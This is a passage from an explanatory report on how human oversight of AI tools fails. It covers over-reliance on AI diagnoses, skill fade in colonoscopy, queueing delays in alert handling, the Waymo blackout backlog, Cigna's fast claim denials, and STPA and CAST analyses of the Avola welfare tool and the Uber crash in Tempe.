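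In an earlier experiment, experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

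In both experiments, the advice was wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, in half of the doctors' cases and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The size of the loss could therefore be quite different in real work. Frequent errors might make people suspicious, so that they catch a larger share of them than they would if errors were rare and they had less reason to check.

### Order, explanations and confidence

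It is too early to require that people always record their own judgement before they see the AI's, though the order may matter for particular errors. This rule is often suggested because someone who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. The doctors in the CORA study had already committed to an answer, but they still gave up about a third of their correct ones when CORA disagreed and was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received AI advice as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources.

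The order of the cases may matter too. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped make the system seem credible before it began to make errors. A hospital could accidentally create the same effect by introducing a tool with easy cases.

Citations are meant to help users check an answer, but in the CORA study they only partly did so. When CORA was right and the doctor wrong, doctors switched to the right answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A cited passage can seem to support an answer because it covers the right disease, even if it lacks the fact needed to settle the question.

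These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the convincing citations at random, so doctors may have found a citation persuasive because they were already unsure of their answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would settle this by varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations separately.

Explanations have given mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, gave no clear improvement over working alone.

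The ranked list seemed to encourage over-reliance. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% for wrong diagnoses in the other formats. Each figure is based on at most seven of the 20 cases.

The benefit of step-by-step reasoning may also have come partly from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the first entry in its list. In cases where the formats were all correct or all incorrect, the researchers found no significant advantage for the step-by-step version, but a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness did favour it. The study gives some support for showing the reasoning, but it doesn't overturn the nursing result, where annotations didn't protect people from a wrong prediction.

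A confidence signal could help if it is low when the advice is wrong. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a confidence rating supplied by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

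The traffic-light ratings are one of the more practical ideas in the research because software can produce them automatically. But the trial used planted errors, which may be unusually easy for other models to detect. If several models share a gap in knowledge, a wrong answer could get a green light, and doctors might then be even less likely to reject it. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which helped.

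A tool that shows no evidence can have the opposite problem. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were often sceptical because they couldn't see how a model had reached its diagnosis. *The need to move away from agential-AI* (Cabitza, Campagner and Simone, 2021) describes an experiment in which clinicians saw two diagnoses for each of three heart recordings, one labelled as an AI system's and the other as a senior cardiologist's. Both diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers swapped the labels at random. Clinicians who accepted one of them chose the one labelled as the cardiologist's 57% of the time and the one labelled as the AI's 43%. The labels caused this difference, although the researchers had also mentioned the cardiologist's 26 years of experience, which probably added to it.

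### How much do professionals gain overall?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most-cited summary of earlier research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The combination can do worse than the AI alone because, as in the invented example above, people working with a model that is right most of the time have few errors to catch and many correct answers to overrule.

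Those experiments predate today's language models, but doctors using GPT-4 had a similar problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to the model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed much of what it could offer.

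In more recent trials, the gain from using AI over working alone is more encouraging. The randomised trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* included 68 students. Students with a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI also helped doctors, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

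Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports how real patients fared with CONCERN, a system that helps nurses notice when a patient is deteriorating. Compared with usual care, CONCERN shortened the average hospital stay by more than half a day and reduced the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Patients were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care, which may mean that staff recognised serious illness sooner. These results include the effects of any over-reliance or under-reliance on the system, so its benefits seem to have outweighed the harm from those errors. The results do not show what happened to patients when CONCERN was wrong.

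A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool should compare staff using the tool with staff without it. To decide whether a person should keep checking the output, it also needs to know how well the tool does alone. On the available evidence, buying a good tool is often easier to justify than assuming that a human check will make it safe.

Asking staff whether a tool helps is a poor substitute for either comparison. In a 2025 study by the non-profit METR, cited by AI Frontiers, software developers using AI tools took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster.

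### Do students with written cases behave like staff at work?

A hospital could reasonably object that almost all the people in the nursing study were students, who joined through a course and had no real patients at risk. An experienced nurse might have dismissed the red bar, and might also know from months of use that the software does badly with certain patients.

The 12 licensed nurses supplied only 120 of the 4,620 ratings, or under 3%, which is too few to resolve this objection. If those ratings were spread evenly, there would be about 30 per condition, and only a few of those would concern the most misleading predictions. The researchers accounted for participants' clinical experience in their analysis, which makes the comparison between tools fairer but doesn't establish that experienced nurses respond to a wrong prediction as students do. The nurses' participation shows only that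 the task was also suitable for professionals.

Other studies give better evidence on whether experience helps people recover from AI mistakes. The dermatology study included 20 doctors with at least ten years' experience after their training, and the radiologists in the GPT-4 study had an average of 13.6 years. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists lost a lot of accuracy. In the heart-recording experiment, experienced readers rejected both wrong diagnoses 50% of the time, compared with 25% for other readers. Morey and his colleagues write in AI Frontiers that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from AI mistakes. That seems too strong as a general claim, since experience helped in both the mammogram and heart-recording experiments, but relying on experience alone would be unwise.

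The other half of the objection, about written cases, is harder to dismiss because all these experiments used them or something similar. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient and count the breaths again, which would help her reject a wrong score. But she also has other patients, interruptions and a doctor who may not want another call, while participants in an experiment can concentrate on one case. People could therefore perform better or worse at work than in the experiments, probably depending on how easily they can check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify.

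Such an experiment is good evidence that a particular display can mislead people, but it only weakly indicates how often this will happen on a given ward. Finding that people give a red bar more weight than the patient's own data is still useful, because a developer can redesign the screen before anyone uses it on patients.

### Skills that fade with use

An hour-long test, or one given only in the first week of using an AI tool, cannot show how months of use affect people's abilities. If staff stop making a judgement themselves, they may get worse at it. They would then catch fewer of the tool's errors and do worse when the tool is unavailable.

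The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI to point out possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

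The fall fits the idea that the doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study was observational, with no random assignment and no comparison group that carried on without AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did more colonoscopies after AI was introduced (1,382 in total, 648 without AI and 734 with it) than before (795), so doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

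Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, something else had probably changed too, perhaps the patients or the workload.

Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After several weeks of waiting for the software to mark growths, they might have searched less carefully when it was off. A reminder might correct that fairly quickly, whereas a lost skill would need practice. To tell these apart, researchers could ask doctors at centres with and without AI to examine the same recorded colonoscopies at intervals, with no AI and a clear instruction to search the whole image. If the doctors who had used AI still missed more growths, they would probably need regular practice without it.

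## Errors from timing, workload and handovers

Skilled staff with an accurate model can still fail a patient if nobody reaches the patient in time. On the invented ward, the doctor had two sicker patients waiting when the nurse phoned. Even if the software had correctly shown a high score, the doctor might have seen the other two first and arrived too late for this one, without any output or judgement being wrong.

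Work can fail when more requests arrive than the available people can handle, when each check gets too little time, or when information is lost as work passes from one party to the next. Testing the model alone won't reveal these problems, and neither will most experiments on over-reliance, because nobody in them is waiting for the work to be finished.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. Its simplest formula gives the average time an alert waits before someone starts on it:

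average wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Here λ (lambda) is the average number of alerts that arrive per hour, and μ (mu) is the average number staff can handle per hour if they work without a break. Suppose staff can handle 12 an hour, or one every five minutes. If 9 alerts arrive an hour, each waits 9 / (12 × 3) = 0.25 hours on average, which is 15 minutes. If 11 arrive, the average wait is 11 / (12 × 1) = 0.92 hours, or 55 minutes.

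Two extra alerts an hour have such a large effect because they use up most of the staff's spare time. Alerts sometimes arrive close together by chance, and staff need spare time to catch up afterwards. With 9 alerts an hour, they are free a quarter of the time, but with 11, only a twelfth. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate. It treats the staff as one person who takes alerts in order of arrival, with handling times that follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long). It also assumes that every alert stays in the queue until it is handled, and that the system has run long enough for average waits to stabilise. Few wards fit this description exactly. If several nurses share the same total workload, alerts usually wait less than the formula predicts, and if alerts come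 in bursts, they wait longer. But in almost any realistic version of the model, waits rise steeply near full capacity.

### A more sensitive model can delay treatment

Suppose the hospital lowers the score at which the software raises an alert. The model's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, rises from 80% to 88%. But alerts also rise from 9 to 11 an hour, and many of them are false.

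Under the same assumptions, the share of alerts that wait longer than t hours is (λ/μ) × e^(−(μ − λ)t). Setting t to half an hour gives the results below.

| Invented example, staff can handle 12 alerts an hour | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per hour | 9 | 11 |
| Deteriorating patients flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 88 |
| Average wait | 15 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Alerts that staff start on within half an hour | 83% | 44% |
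| Deteriorating patients whose alert staff start on within half an hour | 67 | 39 |

A test of the model would show an improvement, although far fewer patients get prompt attention.

Staff could always answer the highest-scoring alerts first. The nine alerts above the old threshold would then wait about 18 minutes on average, only slightly longer than before. But the two new alerts would wait about 3 hours and 40 minutes, so the extra patients the lower threshold was meant to help might gain little. It would work better to add enough staff to handle 15 alerts an hour, because all 11 would then wait about 11 minutes on average. A hospital should therefore estimate how many extra alerts to expect, and decide who will answer them, before it lowers a threshold.

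### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark intersections and stayed there.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

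The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services, later asked Waymo what had happened. Waymo (2026) replied that some signals were dark from noon but caused no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help, such as an answer from a remote worker. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these cases, and people had to retrieve it in the others. Waymo says some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

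Each car's request for confirmation was probably reasonable, since a wrong decision at an intersection can kill someone. But one power cut made many cars send requests at once. The queueing formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so a company that planned its staffing from an average day would have badly underestimated the wait. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking each other. Remote staff who handle each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because they may need to move particular cars first.

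A backlog can also last long after the surge that caused it. Suppose 20 requests arrive in an hour and staff can handle 12, leaving eight. If arrivals then fall to 9 an hour, staff need about 2 hours and 40 minutes more to catch up.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. The city sent out an ambulance at 5.14 pm, and it came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff phoned the hotline at 5.28 and 5.55 to ask when a Waymo team would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

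According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed its answers to first responders on the hotline as well as to cars. The hotline had also failed one evening in June 2025, when, SFMTA says, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars in the December figures can be hard to separate from those of the outage, and that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

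### Did Waymo have too few remote staff?

The published figures can't confirm the obvious explanation, which is too few staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

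CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports a different cause, which is that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Waymo's reply to the CPUC doesn't mention this. If it is true, some requests may never have reached a remote worker, and extra staff could not have answered them. Waymo could check by comparing the time each car sent a request with the time the centre received it.

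Waymo has since set up an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. Reducing requests is probably more practical than keeping enough staff on duty for a rare disaster, although the hotline still needs people to answer it. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to ensure that companies have backup remote operations (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), but without knowing the cause it is impossible to say whether the December fixes failed.

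California's regulators have taken several decisions since the outage, but these have not established its cause:

- In August 2026, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that they had asked how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and that its reply answered the question. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut, but staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review.
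- The commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, comes from the same proceeding in which Waymo described the outage. It deals with matters such as permits and airports, and the outage is not among its listed issues.
- The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces. The department had opened its proposed rules for comment in April 2025 (California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*), so the rule-making began well before the outage.

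The explanation still rests mainly on Waymo's own account of what happened inside its remote assistance centres. The city's records support the timing and the slow answers, but they can't show what was happening in those centres.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

An organisation can also keep its queue short by spending less time on each item. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the health insurer Cigna had done this with claims for payment. Its PXDX system checked each claim against the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. If they didn't match, the system sent the claim to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022,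 spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would mean hiring many more doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had worked 40 hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

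Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. The company declined to give further details.

Nobody can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, Cigna's process had only one real check, the list, although the doctor's signature made it look as if there were two. This differs from over-reliance because, according to the former employees, these doctors had no patient records in front of them to compare with the software's result.

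The speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong, because a carefully made list could be right most of the time. ProPublica describes one incorrect denial, for a $350 blood test that confirmed a man's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld it because the man had no previously documented deficiency, but an independent reviewer overturned it. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were correct. A better test would be to have independent doctors review the full files for a random sample of denials.

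Two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California. They alleged that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, according to The Hospitalist. They also cited an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, which probably comes from ProPublica and not a separate measurement. A complaint contains only allegations, so it doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law.

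### When AI writes code faster than people can check it

Software teams can run into the same problem. In most of them, a colleague has to approve a developer's code change before release. Suppose a team's reviewers can check 12 changes a day and developers submit 9. By the queueing formula, a change waits a quarter of a working day on average. If an AI coding tool raises submissions to 11, the average wait grows to more than nine-tenths of a day. At 18 submissions, the reviewers can keep up only by spending less time on each change, about 27 minutes instead of 40 in an eight-hour day. Some of the effort developers saved in writing code has moved to the reviewers.

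A long review queue delays releases but doesn't by itself let errors into them. Hurried reviews are more likely to do that. A manager who sees that the team is writing far more code but releasing only slightly more can't tell whether quality has changed. The reviewers may be overloaded, or many of the new changes may not be worth releasing. To judge quality, the manager would also need to know how long each review took and how many faults users later found per change.

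Standard tests of AI rarely measure the work people do to catch its errors. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of how healthcare agents are evaluated. These agents are AI systems that carry out several steps of a task with little supervision. An agent could therefore score well while creating more checking than a hospital has staff for.

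### What goes missing at a handover

Suppose the ward software estimates, without a recent blood result, that a patient has a 35% chance of deteriorating. The screen shows this as "high risk". The nurse tells the doctor that "the AI has flagged him", and at the end of her shift the doctor tells a colleague that "the AI says yes". Each step shortens the message in an ordinary way, but the colleague never learns that the patient will probably be fine, or that a blood result due in ten minutes could change the estimate.

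The colleague may also count the same evidence twice. He hears that the software flagged the patient and that the doctor is worried. These sound like two reasons for concern, but the doctor may be worried only because of the flag. But people can add useful information at a handover, as the nurses who relayed alerts at Duke did.

In reports of the Waymo outage, a count of stops was probably mistaken for a count of cars. Waymo told the CPUC about 1,593 stops, made by at most 829 cars. SFCTA, in its summary of the city hearing, wrote that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. An emergency planner who relied on that summary would expect nearly twice as many stranded cars as there could have been.

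AI agents can lose information in this way too. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on medical systems made of several agents that each performed well alone. These agents rarely invented facts in isolation, but once linked they did so at rates approaching 14%, because errors from earlier agents led later ones to make things up.

It would help if the nurse gave a fuller message, such as "35% at half past two, no blood result yet". The doctor would then know how uncertain the estimate is and when to ask again. But if longer messages add just 30 seconds to the five minutes that each alert takes, staff can handle only 10.9 alerts an hour instead of 12. With 9 arriving an hour, the average wait rises from 15 minutes to 26. Showing the time and the missing result beside the score on the screen would be better, because the nurse could read them out without searching.

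### How records reveal each problem

An investigator can often tell timing, workload and handover errors apart if the system records when each request arrived, when someone started on it, when they finished and what they decided. Records of overrides, where a person rejects the software's output, are especially useful.

| Problem | Time stamps | Queue length | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many requests | Long waits before anyone starts; handling time about the same | Grows and stays long | Little change in the cases that staff reach |
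| Too little time per check | Handling time falls | May stay short | Become rare, especially in busy periods |
| Information lost at a handover | May look normal | May look normal | More common when the receiver opens the original record |

Queue length alone would be misleading at a company like Cigna, where fast sign-offs could keep the queue short. It is more useful on a ward, because in a settled system the average number of alerts waiting equals λ times the average wait. In the earlier example, about two alerts are waiting on average when 9 arrive an hour, and about ten when 11 arrive. A manager who hasn't measured the delay can therefore estimate it by dividing the average number of waiting alerts by λ.

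Few overrides might mean that staff are rushing or that the model is usually right. Comparing busy and quiet hours helps show which. If nurses override 8% of alerts in quiet hours and 2% in busy ones, and the patients are similar, the model's accuracy can't easily explain the difference.

Lost information is the hardest of these problems to find in a log, because a misleading message can still arrive on time. The investigator has to compare what one person sent with what the next person understood, perhaps by listening to recorded calls or asking the receiver to repeat the message.

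The times also have to cover the whole delay, including the half hour before the ward assistant typed her reading. In San Francisco, Waymo published the number of stops but not how long each lasted or where it happened, and SFMTA says the company's confidentiality claims keep the detailed data from the city. A three-minute stop on a side street counts the same in Waymo's total as a forty-minute stop in front of an ambulance.

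## Finding failures in supervision, management and rules

Cigna's internal documents gave the average time its doctors spent on a denial, but an investigator cannot tell from a figure like that why the company organised the work that way. To find out, the investigator has to look at the people who set the targets, staffing levels and rules, and at what they knew about the results.

In 2004, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. Control here means anything that keeps work within safe limits, including alarms, supervisors, training courses and laws.

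In a control loop, a controller directs a process, gets feedback on what happened, and adjusts. On the invented ward, the hospital's managers control the scoring software by setting the cut-off between "low" and "medium". To know whether the cut-off is safe, they need to hear about patients who got worse despite a low score. If nobody collects those cases, the managers will probably leave the cut-off alone. Patients could then be harmed even though the software works as designed and nobody has broken a rule.

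An analyst links such loops into a control structure, which maps who or what directs each process, from the operator up to the regulator, and what feedback they receive. The analyst can trace representations to find where the ward's 24 became 14, and use the control structure to find who could have prevented that and whether they had the information to do so.

### STPA, for accidents that have not happened yet

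Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding weaknesses in advance. Engineers mainly use it for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025). It has four steps, which the invented ward can illustrate.

1. **Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system wants to avoid, such as a patient dying of a treatable illness. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to the loss, such as a patient getting worse while the staff think he is stable. The analyst turns each hazard round into a constraint, for example that staff must learn of any deterioration within half an hour.
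2. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive. Every constraint needs at least one controller to enforce it, so a constraint without one is already a finding.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** These are instructions or actions that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. The analyst checks every action on the map against that list. The nurse might not phone the doctor, might phone about the wrong patient, might phone an hour late, or might hang up before she has given the breathing rate.
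4. **Loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why somebody would act in that way. The nurse might not phone because the score is low, or because the doctor was rude last time. These reasons need different remedies, and the analyst repeats the process after changing the design.

The third step is fairly mechanical, which helps people consider errors they would not otherwise have thought of. The fourth depends much more on knowing the work. For example, someone who had never dealt with a tired doctor at three in the morning might not think to include rudeness.

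### Avola, a Dutch welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues at TU Delft, 2026) applied STPA to Avola, a program that caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city use to assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. The city's public algorithm register has entries on 18 algorithms in use. The researchers wanted to know how much of the system around Avola an outsider could reconstruct from its entry.

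Avola is a rule engine. It applies rules that people have written, in this case the laws on benefits, and legal experts check the result. An expert could in principle read every rule, which is rarely possible with a model that has learned its patterns from data. STPA still applies because it examines who checks the output and who hears about mistakes. Even correct rules will give a wrong answer if the applicant's data is out of date. Caseworkers may also trust a rule engine more than a learned model because it seems only to apply the law.

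Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the city, three in algorithm governance and one as Avola's product owner, who commissions and manages its development. Two were researchers for the municipal ombudsman, which mediates disputes between citizens and the city. The other two advised civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Six of the eight attended a three-hour workshop, where each added to a printed map of the system. The research team combined the six maps and carried out the rest of the STPA themselves.

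At the bottom of the control structure, a caseworker decides on a citizen's application with Avola's recommendation on the screen. The product owner manages changes to Avola, which a contractor called Bizzomate developed. Other city staff assess the risks and maintain the register. They and the product owner report to the aldermen, local politicians who approve or reject such systems. The aldermen report to the city council, and the interior ministry and parliament are above the council. Citizens send feedback upwards through complaints, the ombudsman and the courts.

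The table gives four of the unsafe control actions that the researchers identified.

| Unsafe control action | How it could happen | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker approves a wrong recommendation | The citizen's data is out of date, and the caseworker assumes that a program applying the law must be right | An eligible person gets no benefits |
| Nobody requests a correction to Avola, so its developers do not make one | Staff deal with complaints one at a time and never look for a pattern | The same error affects more people |
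| The ombudsman cannot answer a citizen's complaint | The city's documents mention "legal tests" of Avola but do not describe them | The citizen cannot contest the decision |
| Civil society organisations cannot challenge Avola on technical grounds | The city's risk assessment contains no error rates | Errors in Avola persist |

The first scenario is a familiar case of over-reliance. The second is more revealing because it can happen without anyone being careless. The city passes a complaint to the caseworker responsible for the case, who might correct that decision without learning that a colleague had seen the same error the week before. The complaints procedure could then work well for each person who complained and still leave a faulty rule in place for everyone else. The last two are closer to missing feedback than to control actions, and an analyst could just as well record them that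 way, because the ombudsman and the organisations lack information rather than giving a wrong instruction.

### What the register did not reveal

Avola's entry in the register stresses that caseworkers make the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff. The entry also does not explain how the city handles complaints in practice. It lists the city's data protection and fundamental rights assessments only as "Yes", without stating who took part or what the findings were.

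The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. One question in it was how the city measured Avola's errors, and the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a number, nobody outside the city can check that the errors are marginal. A city staff member suggested that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly. Bizzomate may also have tested Avola more carefully than the document shows.

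A careful reader of that document could have spotted the missing error rate without STPA. The control structure is still useful because it shows how many safeguards depend on that rate. Without the rate, the city cannot easily notice a pattern in complaints, and an outside organisation has little evidence to take to court.

The researchers found no evidence of rights violations and did not establish that Avola had wrongly denied anyone benefits. Their scenarios describe what could happen. No caseworkers, applicants or developers took part in the study, which is a serious gap because the first scenario is about how caseworkers think. The city could start to fill it by asking caseworkers how often they overrule Avola and what happens when they do.

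### CAST and the Uber crash in Tempe

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same ideas to an accident that has already happened. The analyst starts from the loss and draws the control structure as it was at the time of the accident. For each controller, the analyst asks what it should have done, what it did, and why that made sense given the information available. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) sorts the flaws to look for into three groups: constraints that nobody enforced properly, control actions that people or machines carried out badly, and inadequate or missing feedback.

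On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The fullest account is the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame for them.

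A self-driving Uber SUV was travelling at 45 miles per hour when its system detected a woman crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The system classified her as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive explains that these changes left the system unable to predict her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes an NTSB finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

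The system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 70 to 80 feet from the woman, too close for the system to avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency if braking could only soften the crash, and relied on the operator in those cases. The operator had looked down about six seconds before impact, and her phone records show that she was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

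The NTSB did not present its findings as a CAST analysis, but they fit one well.

| Controller | What it should have done | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving system | Recognise people on the road and avoid them | It never predicted the woman's path and did not brake for her |
| Volvo's factory safety systems | Warn of a collision and brake | Uber had deactivated them during automated driving without fully replacing them |
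| The operator | Watch the road and take over | She was looking at her phone; an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced the impact |
| Uber's test division | Plan for the system's limits and keep operators attentive | It assessed risks inadequately, had removed the second operator and rarely checked how operators behaved |
| The state of Arizona | Allow only adequately safe tests on public roads | It had no safety-focused process for approving tests |
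| The federal road safety regulator | Check companies' safety plans | Companies could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment |

A CAST analyst would then look for the reasons behind these decisions. Stanton and colleagues write that Uber's engineers disabled the Volvo braking system because false alarms could make the car drive erratically. The NTSB found that a tablet in the car had made monitoring simpler, which may have made a second operator seem unnecessary. Both decisions were understandable, but each removed a backup. In an emergency, the driving system relied on the operator, who no longer had a colleague beside her to notice that she was looking down.

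The company also lacked feedback it could easily have had. A camera in the car recorded the operator, so managers could have checked a few recordings each week to see whether operators were watching the road. The NTSB found that managers rarely did this. It attributed this and Uber's other failings to an inadequate safety culture, and noted that the division lacked staff with a background in safety management.

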